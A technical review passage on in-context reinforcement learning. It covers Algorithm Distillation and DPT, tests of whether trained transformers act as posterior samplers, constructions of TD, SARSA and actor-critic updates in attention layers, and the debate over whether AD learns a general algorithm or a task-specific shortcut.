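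The task matters again when the context omits something that influenced the source algorithm. A sliding window leaves out older steps, thinned logs skip episodes, and the log of one A3C actor omits what the other 99 found. The source agent's next action then depends on the missing evidence, which the task helps to predict. The main experiments of Laskin and colleagues had short windows and multi-actor logs, so exact prediction there required a posterior over tasks. The task also matters when the demonstrator knows the goal, as with a noise schedule or the hand-built teacher of Kwon and colleagues.

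Missing history can also bring back the problem of self-delusion. In an extreme case, the window holds a single pull. Half of the training windows come from beginners who choose at random, and half from experienced learners who always pull the better machine. Suppose the window shows a failed pull of machine 1. It could come from an experienced learner in task A, a beginner in task A or a beginner in task B, with relative weights of 2, 1 and 4. The experienced learner will certainly repeat the pull and each beginner will do so half the time, so the correct prediction is that the agent pulls machine 1 again with probability 4.5/7 ≈ 0.64. A model that acts on this prediction would tend to repeat a pull that it chose at random and that failed. A longer window reduces the problem because it shows whether the agent is still choosing at random. This might partly explain why AD needs several episodes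 of context.

### Testing trained models against the theory

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Purdue University, October 2026) tests trained models against two properties that every posterior sampler must have. Its definition of a posterior sampler allows any prior over tasks and any fixed rule for turning a sampled task into an action, so a model can't fail merely because its prior differs from the training distribution.

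The first property is that a posterior sampler gives the same action probabilities for any two contexts in which each machine has the same number of pulls and the same total reward. This holds in a bandit with normally distributed rewards and known noise variance because these numbers are a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the context helps to identify the task. The group altered contexts in two ways that preserve these numbers. They sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward, and they replaced each machine's rewards with its average plus random noise that sums to zero.

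A posterior sampler's beliefs are also a martingale, meaning that the probability it expects to hold after the next observation equals the one it holds now. In the two-machine game, after one success on machine 1, the probability that machine 1 is better is 0.8. The chance that another pull of it pays is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A success would raise the probability to 0.94 and a failure would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8, which equals the current probability apart from rounding. If the average were higher, the player should already have given machine 1 a higher probability.

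Testing this requires a model that can simulate future rewards as well as actions, which DPT can't do. The group built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in logs of Thompson sampling, so it resembles AD with reward prediction added.

They trained all three on bandits with normal rewards, with rewards of 0 or 1, and with linear structure. In each test of the sufficient statistic, they compared a model's action probabilities before and after the alteration on 5,000 contexts and tested whether the average difference was zero. In each martingale test, they had the model simulate 5,000 continuations of one starting context and tested whether the average action probabilities had changed.

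All three models failed every test of the sufficient statistic. For plain DPT, the p-values (the probability of an average difference at least this large if the true average were zero) ranged from about 0.0002 to less than $10^{-300}$. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two, both in the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, where the p-values were 0.099 and 0.094.

These p-values show that the violations are real, but they make moderate violations look large, because the p-value for a given average shift shrinks as the number of contexts grows. With five machines and 5,000 contexts, a p-value of $10^{-100}$ corresponds to an average shift of about 0.3 standard deviations of the differences, and one of $10^{-300}$ to about 0.5. How much these shifts change an action's probability depends on how widely the differences vary.

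Part of the failure under sorting may come from the architecture. The original DPT of Lee and colleagues has no position signal, but the Purdue version learns one. The Purdue group therefore trained versions of DPT and DPT′ that can't respond to order, so sorting made no difference. Both still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

The replaced rewards were also unlike anything in training. Their added noise was uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, while the training rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3. An exact posterior sampler would ignore the difference, but a trained network had no examples to learn this from. The theorem assumes that the models are posterior samplers on all contexts. The test shows that they aren't, but it is weaker evidence about how close they come on ordinary contexts.

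The martingale result for DPT′ has a separate weakness. DPT′ is trained to predict the reward of the best machine, but a simulated continuation uses that prediction as the reward for whichever machine the model samples. On average, the best machine gives a higher reward than a sampled one, so the simulated rewards are probably too high, and even a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail the test. GDPT's reward labels come from the machines in the log, so its failures are more informative.

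### Good play without exact posterior sampling

GDPT's performance was close to Thompson sampling's despite these failures. In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's online regret and its choices from fixed logs were about as good as Thompson sampling's, although its action probabilities differed measurably. DPT′ also came close with fixed logs. Plain DPT did worse, and the Purdue group reports a gap between its regret and Thompson sampling's. Lee and colleagues had found that the two matched, and the added position signal may account for some of the difference.

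A model can achieve low regret and still fail tests of whether it computes a posterior, because regret measures only lost reward. If two machines pay 0.90 and 0.89 on average, a model that favors the worse one loses only 0.01 on average each time it pulls it, but its action probabilities may be far from those the posterior implies. Matching Thompson sampling's regret is therefore weak evidence that a model computes a posterior.

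Other tests of whether trained networks are Bayesian have had mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violated the martingale property and that their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on prediction and bandit tasks and found that they behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents. The two also had a similar computational structure, since one could approximately simulate the other. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often came close to accurate but slow Bayesian methods on statistical problems.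 Such approximate agreement is compatible with the Purdue group's rejections, because that group tested for exact equality on average.

The Bayesian account still explains much of DPT's behaviour. It predicts that the model will explore in proportion to its uncertainty, that its behaviour will depend on which tasks were common in training, and that expert-biased contexts will change what it infers from a log. Experiments support at least the first and last predictions. The account explains less about AD, where the training target given a complete history is just the source algorithm. For both methods, it describes the output that training pushes towards, which trained networks only approximate. Proofs that allow for an imperfect fit, such as those in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, must also show that a transformer can carry out the required computation.

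## Which learning algorithms a forward pass can run

A perfect AD model would reproduce its source algorithm. But the source algorithms in the main experiments adjusted whole neural networks over thousands of updates, while a small transformer does a fixed and modest amount of arithmetic per action. The idea that such a network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass is still a hypothesis, as Moeini and colleagues describe it. Some researchers support it by constructing weights that would make a transformer carry out a given algorithm. Others prove that training leads to such weights, and others look for the algorithm inside trained networks.

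Writing down suitable weights shows that a transformer could run a given learning algorithm, but not that training would find those weights. A wide enough network can approximate almost any function, so the useful part of such a proof is the method and how many layers, attention heads and numbers per token it needs.

### What imitation guarantees

*Transformers as Decision Makers* treats AD and DPT as two versions of one procedure. A collecting algorithm produces the logs by playing the training tasks, and an expert supplies the action the network should predict at each step. In AD, the collector and the expert are the same algorithm. In DPT, the expert knows the optimal action, and the network learns to imitate Thompson sampling.

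The main theorem limits how far the trained network's total reward can differ from that of the algorithm it imitates. For $n$ logs of $T$ steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, the difference is at most of order

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many noticeably different algorithms the transformer could represent, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best one among them. The distribution ratio $\mathcal{R}$ measures the mismatch between the imitated algorithm and the collector. To calculate it, take a history that the imitated algorithm produced, divide that algorithm's probability for each action by the collector's, multiply these ratios over all steps, and average the product over histories.

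In AD, every ratio is 1, so $\mathcal{R}=1$. Suppose instead that the collector picks between two machines at random, while the imitated algorithm always chooses one with certainty. Each pull then doubles the product, so $\mathcal{R}=2^T$, which is 1,024 for ten pulls and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. The number of logs must grow in proportion to $\mathcal{R}$ to keep the first term of the bound the same, so ten pulls require about a thousand times as many logs. This is because a random player rarely produces the histories that a good learner would, so the training data contain few of the contexts the network will create when it acts by itself.

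AD therefore avoids the penalty for mismatch, but the theorem guarantees only that it will do about as well as its source algorithm, even if that algorithm is poor. DPT can learn Thompson sampling from a poor collector's data, though it may need far more data to do so. In practice the penalty can be much smaller than the bound suggests. Lee and colleagues trained their Dark Room model on random play, for which the ratio in the bound would be enormous, and the model still searched well online.

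The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights that maximize likelihood on the logs. It does not establish whether gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce a loss, would find them.

To show that $\varepsilon$ can be small, the paper constructs transformers for three standard algorithms.

| Algorithm | Setting | What the layers compute | Number of layers |
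|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Linear bandit with $T$ pulls | An estimate of the hidden reward weights, then a bonus for uncertainty | About $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Thompson sampling | Linear bandit with $T$ pulls | The same estimate, then a random draw that reflects the uncertainty | About $\sqrt{T}$ |
| UCB-VI | Tasks with finitely many states and $H$ steps per episode | Optimistic estimates of the value of each action, working back from the last step | $2H+8$ |

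LinUCB computes the weights that best fit all the rewards so far, with a small penalty on large weights. The constructed transformer finds these weights by accelerated gradient descent, which takes fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent, and spreads the steps over its layers. Thompson sampling also needs the square root of a matrix for its random draw, which the transformer approximates with more layers. For UCB-VI, the transformer exactly matches a slightly softened version of the algorithm.

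Together with the theorem, these constructions give regret bounds for the trained networks. For AD trained on LinUCB logs, with $d$ features per machine, the bound is LinUCB's regret of about $d\sqrt{T}$ plus an error that shrinks with more logs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls to the size of LinUCB's regret only after about $T^{6.5}A^3$ logs, where $A$ is the number of machines. For 100 pulls and five machines, that is about $10^{15}$ logs, which is unrealistic. Lee and colleagues trained a model that matched Thompson sampling on five machines with 100,000 training examples, so the bound explains little about why training works with the amounts of data people use.

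The constructed networks are also much larger than the trained ones. In the Dark Room of Laskin and colleagues, with 81 cells, five actions and 20-step episodes, the UCB-VI construction would need 48 layers and roughly 650,000 numbers per token. Their AD transformer had four layers and 64 numbers per token. It was too small for this construction, though it might have computed a less demanding approximation or a different algorithm.

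### Temporal-difference learning in an attention layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call the constructions above overly complicated and point out that there is no evidence that training would produce them. They looked for a simpler algorithm in a simpler problem, policy evaluation, in which the policy is fixed and the network only estimates the value of each state. A state's value is the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

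Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard method for this. It describes a state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and estimates its value as $w^\top\phi(s)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $R$, it changes the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\left(R+\gamma\,w^\top\phi(s')-w^\top\phi(s)\right)\phi(s)$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error. It is the difference between a newer estimate for $s$, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and the old estimate. If the newer estimate is higher, the update raises the estimate for $s$ by an amount that depends on the step size $\alpha$. A batch version calculates the TD errors for all $n$ recorded transitions with the same $w$ and averages the updates.

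Wang and colleagues showed that one layer of linear attention can perform one batch update. Linear attention has no softmax, so it weights each value by its raw match score, which can be negative. Each transition in the context is one token containing $\phi(s)$, $\gamma\phi(s')$ and the reward. The last token contains the features of the state whose value the user wants, and zeros elsewhere.

The layers change only the third part of each token, a running number that starts as the reward. The reward is also the TD error when all value estimates are zero. In each layer, a transition's token takes the dot product of $\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s')$ with the state features of every transition in the context. It multiplies each dot product by that transition's running number, averages the results, scales the average by $\alpha$ and subtracts it from its own running number. The result is exactly the TD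 error after a batch update. The last token does the same with its own state features, and its running number becomes the negative of the estimated value.

Suppose a path goes from state A to state B with no reward, then from B to the end with a reward of 1. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, and the features are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for the end. With two transitions and a step size of 2, each update adds the full TD error. The table shows the calculation through two layers.

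| Stage | Running number, A to B | Running number, B to end | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first layer, the token for the move from A to B has a match score of −0.9 with the token for the move from B to the end. Subtracting −0.9 × 1 raises the first token's running number from 0 to 0.9, because B is now worth 1 and the move to B is better than expected. The second layer uses this number to raise the estimate for A, after which both estimates are correct and all TD errors are zero.

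The weights $w$ never appear in any token. The tokens hold only the errors those weights would produce, and the output is the value they would give. In this example, each layer carries information about a reward back by one transition, so a chain of ten states would take ten layers. Wang and colleagues also construct linear transformers for several related methods, such as TD for average reward, but leave open whether training would find those.

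For TD itself, they did find the construction in trained networks. They trained three linear attention layers with shared weights on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. All entries of the weight matrices were free to change. They trained the network with TD, applied to its value predictions, which pushed it towards good estimates without specifying how to calculate them. Averaged over 30 training runs, the learned matrices closely matched the construction, apart from their overall scale. The same architecture could have run a related method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it.

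TD emerged only when the training tasks varied enough. It did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task, perhaps because the network could then store much of the answer in its weights. Laskin and colleagues saw something similar in AD, which did not improve on new tasks when trained on only a few.

The mathematical explanation of why training produces TD is less complete. Wang and colleagues prove, for a single layer, that once the weights have a form that implements TD, the average training update keeps them in that form. They do not prove that training brings the weights to that form.

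### Chain of thought as repeated updates

If each layer performs one update, depth limits how much a network can learn from its context. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, avoid this limit by using the same layer many times. In language models, chain of thought means generating intermediate steps before the answer, and here those steps are lists of numbers. The network reads the transitions and the current weights $w_k$, outputs the updated weights $w_{k+1}$ as a new token, and reads that token in the next step.

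With suitable parameters, one linear attention layer turns each step into exactly one batch TD update. Unlike in the previous construction, the weights $w$ are now visible in the sequence. Xie and colleagues prove that, when there is enough data and the step size is small enough, the error after $k$ steps satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(w_k)\le C\left(\left(1-\frac{\alpha\mu}{2}\right)^k\mathcal{L}(w_0)+\epsilon^2\right)$$

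with high probability. The error $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the estimates are from the solution that TD would reach with unlimited data. The constants $C$ and $\mu$ depend on the task, and $\epsilon^2$ comes from having only a finite context.

The first term shrinks by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 0.9, 22 steps reduce the term about tenfold and 44 steps about a hundredfold. The second term doesn't depend on the number of steps and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the context length. So running more steps on the same transitions reduces the error quickly at first and then stops helping. After that, only more transitions reduce it.

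Xie and colleagues also prove that these parameters are a global minimum of a pretraining loss in the limit of many steps, because the loss can't be negative and goes to zero with these parameters. Other parameters could also bring the loss to zero, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds any of them. But in 10 training runs on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with 16 steps each and all matrix entries free to change, the learned matrices had a pattern close to the constructed one.

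### Policy improvement in a single block

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the constructions to SARSA and actor-critic methods, which improve a policy as well as evaluate it. SARSA applies TD learning to pairs of a state and an action. It estimates how good each action is in a given state, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The name comes from the items it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Actor-critic methods keep a separate set of weights for the policy (the actor) and adjust them using the TD errors of a value estimate (the critic).

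Liang and Lai give explicit weights with which a single linear attention block computes one batch update of either method exactly. The input contains a short stretch of experience and the current weights of the value estimate or policy, and the output is the updated weights. An ordinary program then uses the updated weights to choose actions, collects the next stretch of experience and builds the next input.

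At each step, the training program calculates the correct SARSA or actor-critic update and trains the transformer to reduce the squared difference between its output and that update. AD's only targets are the source algorithm's actions.

Liang and Lai prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to the right weights at an exponential rate under two main conditions. Training must start close enough to those weights, and the training tasks must vary enough in their features, rewards and current weights. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover training from an arbitrary starting point.

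Liang and Lai started training with small random values in the parts of the matrices that matter and zeros elsewhere. After 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the learned parts pointed in the same direction as the constructed ones (cosine similarity 1.000). They then froze the weights and tested the block on 100 new random tasks. Its policies improved almost exactly as the teacher's did and came close to the best possible return. The teacher fell short by the same amount, so the gap came from the method and not from poor imitation. The frozen SARSA block also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike those in its training.

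This demonstrates policy improvement with fixed transformer weights, but the surrounding program stores the policy between steps, applies the rule that turns value estimates into actions, and calculates some of the quantities that the actor-critic update needs. When Liang and Lai replaced those quantities with raw policy features, the block no longer recovered the exact actor update. An AD or DPT model has to do all of the program's tasks itself and output an action.

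### From linear attention to the trained models

The transformers in Laskin et al. and Lee et al. use softmax attention, whose weights are always positive. The TD construction depends on negative match scores, such as the −0.9 in the example above, so it does not carry over directly. Liang and Lai found that a block with one softmax head, or one head with ReLU attention (which replaces negative scores with zero), could not match the teacher, but a block with two ReLU heads could. Two are enough because any number $x$ equals $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, so two ReLU heads with opposite signs can together reproduce linear attention.

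*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) adapts the algorithm to softmax attention. Its algorithm, weighted softmax TD, averages the TD errors in the context with softmax weights, so transitions from states that match the current one count more. A transformer with two heads per layer performs one such update per layer. One head updates the value estimate at each position, and the other uses the same calculation, discounted and shifted by one position, for the next state's estimate. Xie and colleagues note that the paper's convergence analysis mostly concerns averages over the whole population of transitions, while their own covers a single finite record. Wang and colleagues also trained softmax transformers and reported the same overall conclusion as for linear ones, although their proofs cover only linear attention.

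The linear attention constructions for discounted TD, SARSA and actor-critic represent each transition as one token, which holds the features for the current and next steps with the discount already applied. An AD transformer receives observations, actions and rewards as separate tokens, so its early layers have to combine them. The TD and SARSA networks also learned from value predictions or a teacher's updates, while AD and DPT learn from actions. The theory therefore makes it plausible that a transformer could run TD on its context, but it does not predict that one trained to imitate actions would.

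### Algorithms found inside trained networks

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, started from networks that nobody had trained to learn. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical-style systems, in which each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. The rule differed between sequences, so a network had to infer it from the context. There were no actions or rewards.

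Their hypothesis was that the network fits a small model of the sequence while reading it. In the simplest case, this model is a matrix $\Phi$ that predicts the next observation $s_{t'+1}$ as $\Phi s_{t'}$, and the network reduces its squared error on the observations up to time $t$,

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\left\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\right\|^2$$

They proved that one linear attention layer can take one step of gradient descent on this error if each token contains both the current and the previous observation. Ordinary input has only one observation per token, so if the hypothesis was right, the early layers of a trained transformer should learn to bind neighbouring observations.

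Von Oswald and colleagues tested this in seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and the other usual components. They used linear probes, which are simple decoders trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but not earlier observations. When the observations showed only part of the system's state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, the probes could recover observations back to position 46.

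A probe can show that the network contains certain information, but it can't show that later layers use that information for gradient descent. The match with the theory is still informative because the theory predicted in advance what the early layers would contain. From this and further analyses, von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training on next-item prediction produced a gradient-based learning algorithm that spans several layers. Whether that algorithm is itself an optimizer is a question about learned optimization.

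The result does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. Gradient descent reduces a fixed loss, $L_t$, while TD moves its estimates towards a target that depends on those estimates. For this reason, Wang and colleagues stress that TD is not a gradient descent method, and they needed different tools to analyse it.

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) is the closest study of a trained in-context reinforcement learner. It trained a three-layer DPT on two kinds of navigation task, a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden reward and a tree-shaped maze. Each state appeared as a random list of ten numbers, with new lists in every test task. Before each decision, the model received a record of exploration it had not produced itself.

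The model learned much faster than Q-learning. In the grid, its return was close to the best possible after a single reward in the context, while tabular Q-learning and DQN did worse even after training to convergence on the same record. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance.

In the tree mazes, Q-learning did as well as the model from states that the explorer had visited before finding the reward, but worse from states visited only after the last reward. For those later states, the record contained only moves away from the reward, so Q-learning had no value to pass back along them. The model could still find its way back, so it had apparently learned that a move in one direction undoes a move in the other. The TD construction would have the same difficulty as Q-learning, since it too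 only passes value backwards along recorded transitions.

Fang and Rajan examined the network's internals and found that the tokens for past transitions stored intermediate results as the network read the record, and the decision token later retrieved them. This strategy fitted neither of the standard families, because it did not gradually improve value estimates, as model-free methods such as Q-learning do, or plan step by step through a learned model of the environment. The TD construction also uses the context tokens as working memory, but it stores TD errors and runs a different algorithm.

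The training tasks may explain why the network did not learn a textbook method. Every grid had the same layout, so the network could learn the geometry during training and then only had to infer which list of numbers belonged to which cell and where the reward was. Wang and colleagues found that TD did not emerge when transitions were fixed, though they used a different training method. The study used small tasks and fixed records rather than a model that explores for itself, and its main analysis concerns the best of five trained networks.

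No comparable study of a trained AD model appears to have been published. Neither the attention plots of Laskin and colleagues nor the built-in lookup of Zisman and colleagues shows which algorithm an ordinary AD model runs.

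## General learning algorithm or task-specific shortcut

Nobody has yet shown which algorithm an ordinary AD model runs, so the claim that it learned a reinforcement learning algorithm is based on its behaviour. Sam Marks argued in a 2022 forum post that a much simpler rule could produce the same behaviour. Tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, which stays fixed during a test run, so a single reward in the context is enough to identify the task. A model can score well by returning to the cell where it last received a reward, or wandering if its context contains no reward.

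Marks suspected that AD had learned roughly this rule plus a few refinements, such as acting less skillfully when the context looks like a beginner's record. The rule needs no planning and works only for returning to a fixed spot in a grid. In his view, the 81 goal positions are different tasks only in a very narrow sense, and the paper's other environments have the same problem.

He also said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn in context to do something quite different, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a reasonably general reinforcement learning algorithm. AD did learn Dark Key-to-Door, but that model was trained on Key-to-Door logs. A slightly longer rule would be enough there, which is to visit the cells that gave reward, in the order in which they gave it.

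### What a Dark Room score can show

The goal lies 4.4 steps from the centre on average, or 4.5 if goals at the centre are excluded. An agent that knows the way earns a reward on the step that reaches the goal and on every step after that, so a goal $d$ steps away is worth $21-d$ per episode. This averages 21 − 4.5 = 16.5 out of a possible 20. No agent can do better, and Marks's rule earns the same from the first episode after it finds the goal, so the final score can't distinguish the rule from a sophisticated learner.

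A general learning algorithm and a task-specific shortcut could differ in how they search. Twenty moves reach at most 20 new cells, about a quarter of the room, so a complete search takes at least four episodes. Four are enough, because the 80 cells around the centre divide into four 4-by-5 blocks, and an agent can snake through one block per episode. Its average return would be about 2.6 in the first episode, 6.8 in the second, 10.9 in the third, 15.0 in the fourth and 16.5 from then on.

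An agent that moves at random reaches only about ten new cells in its first episode. Later episodes cover much of the same ground, because every episode starts at the centre. By a rough estimate, the agent reaches a given corner in about one episode in a hundred. But the test runs lasted 1,000 episodes, so even this agent would reach the corner about ten times. If it went back to the goal after the first visit, it would end at the same 16.5.

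The informative part of a run is therefore the first few episodes, before any reward arrives. Laskin and colleagues report average returns, but not how many different cells the model visited before its first reward. That count would distinguish the two explanations only if it showed a nearly systematic search, which would rule out the wandering that Marks describes. A poor search would fit both, because an A3C agent also wanders until it finds a reward, and a faithful copy would do the same.

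The hard variant of Dark Room has the same problem. It gives a reward of 1 only once per episode, so any agent that remembers the goal and walks back to it gets the maximum reward.

Other situations would distinguish the explanations better. The table shows the behavior expected in them from Marks's rule and from a faithful copy of a gradual learner such as A3C.

| Situation | Return to the rewarded cell | Copy of a gradual learner |
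|---|---|---|
| No reward so far | Wanders and revisits cells | Does the same |
| Episode after the first reward | Walks straight to the goal | Is slightly more likely to head for the goal |
| End of a long run | Earns 16.5 on average | Earns close to 16.5 |
| The goal moves during the run | Keeps going to the old cell until the last reward leaves the context, then wanders | Slowly stops going to the old cell and learns the new one |
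| Dark Key-to-Door, after training on Dark Room only | Keeps returning to the key | Learns to fetch the key, and learns the door too if it comes across it |

Son and colleagues argue that Algorithm Distillation (AD) inherits the slow pace of its source algorithm, which is some evidence for the copy explanation in the second row. But Marks's refinement about clumsy contexts would also account for the slow pace.

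The fourth row concerns a general weakness of training on tasks that never change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that a model trained on histories from such tasks may learn to keep relying on old behaviour that once earned high returns. These histories show clean improvement but contain no examples of an agent detecting that its earlier experience no longer applies. A model trained on them could fail when the goal moves even if it had learned more than Marks's rule, so only success would be informative here.

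The test in the last row is close to Marks's own. It would be easy to run because both environments use a 9 by 9 grid with coordinates as observations.

### Two explanations of the expert distillation result

Laskin and colleagues took the failure of expert distillation (ED) as a sign that a model needs to see learning in its training data. Marks agreed that ED fails to explore but gave the more specific reason that every episode in expert logs reaches the goal, so the reward is nearly always the same and therefore uninformative. He guessed that an ED model picks some goal position from its training data, walks there in every episode, and doesn't react when no reward arrives. A walk to a random cell passes through about 4.5 of the 80 cells, so it would hit the real goal only about 6% of the time. This would produce the flat return curves that ED showed in Dark Room.

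If Marks is right, AD does better than ED because its logs contain both failed and successful episodes, which encourages the network to attend to reward. The logs would not need to show a policy improving through its own experience. The results of Zisman and colleagues, published a year later, fit this account. Their demonstrator never learned, but its records mixed failure with success, and the transformer still improved with practice.

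A later experiment in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It compared the two kinds of training data in a version of Dark Room with added safety costs. The model trained on noise-schedule records failed to generalize to environments outside its training distribution, which the paper attributes to the artificial records not reflecting real learning. If a mix of failure and success were enough, those records should have worked. However, they came from a single optimal policy with added noise, so they show no agent learning to avoid a cost. The result may therefore apply more to tasks with both rewards and costs than to the original Dark Room, which has only a reward.

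### The bandit test

The AD paper does contain one experiment in which the test tasks differ systematically from the training tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained AD on UCB logs from bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. During training, the reward tended to be on the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. At test time, it tended to be on the even-numbered arms 95% of the time. They scored each method as

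$$\frac{r-r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{UCB}}-r_{\text{random}}}$$

so random play scores 0 and UCB scores 1. AD did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed tasks. RL² learned the training distribution well but did worse than AD on the reversed one. ED beat random play on the training distribution but was well behind the other two.

A model that had only learned to prefer odd arms would have failed this test, so AD must have been using the rewards in its context. But the test is easier than it looks because UCB applies the same formula to each arm's own pulls and rewards, regardless of the arm's number. The correct prediction for any given history is therefore the same in training and at test time.

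Only the frequency of the histories changes between training and test. An even arm is the good one in about 5% of training tasks and 95% of test tasks, so these cases are not new at test time. A model that fits its training data well, including the even-arm minority, will pass the test.

The comparison with RL² is also less favourable to AD than it seems. RL² is trained to earn as much reward as possible on tasks where odd arms usually win, so it is right to prefer odd arms on those tasks. A perfect DPT would have the same preference, and with an empty context it would give each odd arm a probability of 19% and each even arm 1%. AD avoids this preference because it imitates UCB, which has none. Its advantage over RL² on the reversed tasks therefore comes mainly from UCB.

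The bandit test also does little to answer Marks because, like moving a goal to a new cell, it changes only where the reward is likely to be. In a bandit, repeating the arm that has given the most reward is already most of a good learning algorithm, so a shortcut and a real algorithm can differ only a little. A stronger test would change the structure of the task, for example by adding an arm whose reward gives information about the other arms. A standard AD model couldn't attempt a task with an extra arm, because its last layer has a fixed number of outputs.

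### Replies to the objection

One reader replied to the post that Watermaze is a much larger environment than Dark Room, with camera images as observations. Marks answered that the same rule works there, since the platform never moves and the agent only has to return to where the previous successful episode ended. Perception is harder because the agent must recognize that place from images, but it has no more to learn about the task than in Dark Room.

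The same reader also asked why AD seems to improve faster than its source algorithm, even though it trains on entire learning histories, including thousands of clumsy steps. The reader wondered whether copying the last good episode is so easy to learn that it overrides the rest of what AD learns, which would support Marks. But a model that matched the pace of a single A3C actor's log would also look fast, because that actor benefits from what the other 99 find.

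Marks's second doubt was about context windows. In a large environment with random outcomes, an agent needs many samples to estimate how likely each outcome is, and old samples keep dropping out of the context. He expected abilities gained in context to remain negligible compared with those gained through ordinary training. He later said he still thought so, after context windows had grown considerably.

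Ma and colleagues offer a partial answer by compressing the context. They argue that much of the record of an agent's interactions is redundant, so a short summary can keep what matters. How short it can be depends on the task. A summary of a ten-armed bandit needs only 20 numbers, the pulls and total payoff of each arm, however long the game lasts. Even in Dark Room, a full table counting how often each action led from one cell to another would have 81 × 5 × 81 = 32,805 entries. Most would be zero, because each move there has only one outcome, but in the random environments Marks had in mind a move can have several. So far, Recurrent AD has worked only in small environments.

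### New goals and rules in the same kind of world

Many later experiments are as narrow as Dark Room. For example, Beaussant and Mounsif's robot tasks differ only in a target position, a speed or a direction. Lee and colleagues' scrambled controls are an exception, though from a small family of tasks, because remembering a position doesn't help when the actions change meaning.

The XLand-MiniGrid tests by Nikulin and colleagues are much more varied. Each task has a goal and up to nine hidden rules. A rule might remove two adjacent objects and put a new one in their place. The agent may have to trigger several rules in the right order to reach the goal. It has six actions and sees only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid. The objects move to new random positions at every reset, so returning to the location of the last reward does not help. The knowledge that carries over between episodes is about which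 objects matter and what they do.

AD did improve with practice here. Nikulin and colleagues trained it on a simpler dataset, with 10,000 tasks and no rules, and on the full dataset, with 28,876 tasks. They tested three trained models on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes each. With the simpler dataset, the average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. With the full dataset, the model reached a similar return faster, perhaps because it had seen a wider range of tasks.

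This gain is small, closing only about a fifth of the gap between AD's starting point and the average return of 0.915 that the source agents reached on the simpler tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AD, because Nikulin and colleagues had discarded source runs that ended below 0.3 and the source agents trained on far more experience, with 8,192 copies of the environment running in parallel. But even on tasks from its own training set, AD solved those with few rules and did worse as the number of rules grew. It had therefore not finished learning its training tasks, so its weakness on new ones may not be a failure to generalize.

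Nikulin and colleagues list the logs as a possible source of poor performance. The source algorithm couldn't converge within its training budget on many of the harder tasks, so they first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the goal and the rules visible. They then hid this information and recorded the agent as it trained further on each task. As a result, many of the logs start at a high return and show little of the early phase, when an agent still performs poorly.

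DPT failed to learn in context even on the simplest tasks. The paper attributes this to the limited view. DPT reads a set of separate interactions, and a 5 by 5 patch often doesn't show what state the environment is in. The labels were also imperfect because they came from each source agent's final policy, as the optimal actions couldn't be computed.

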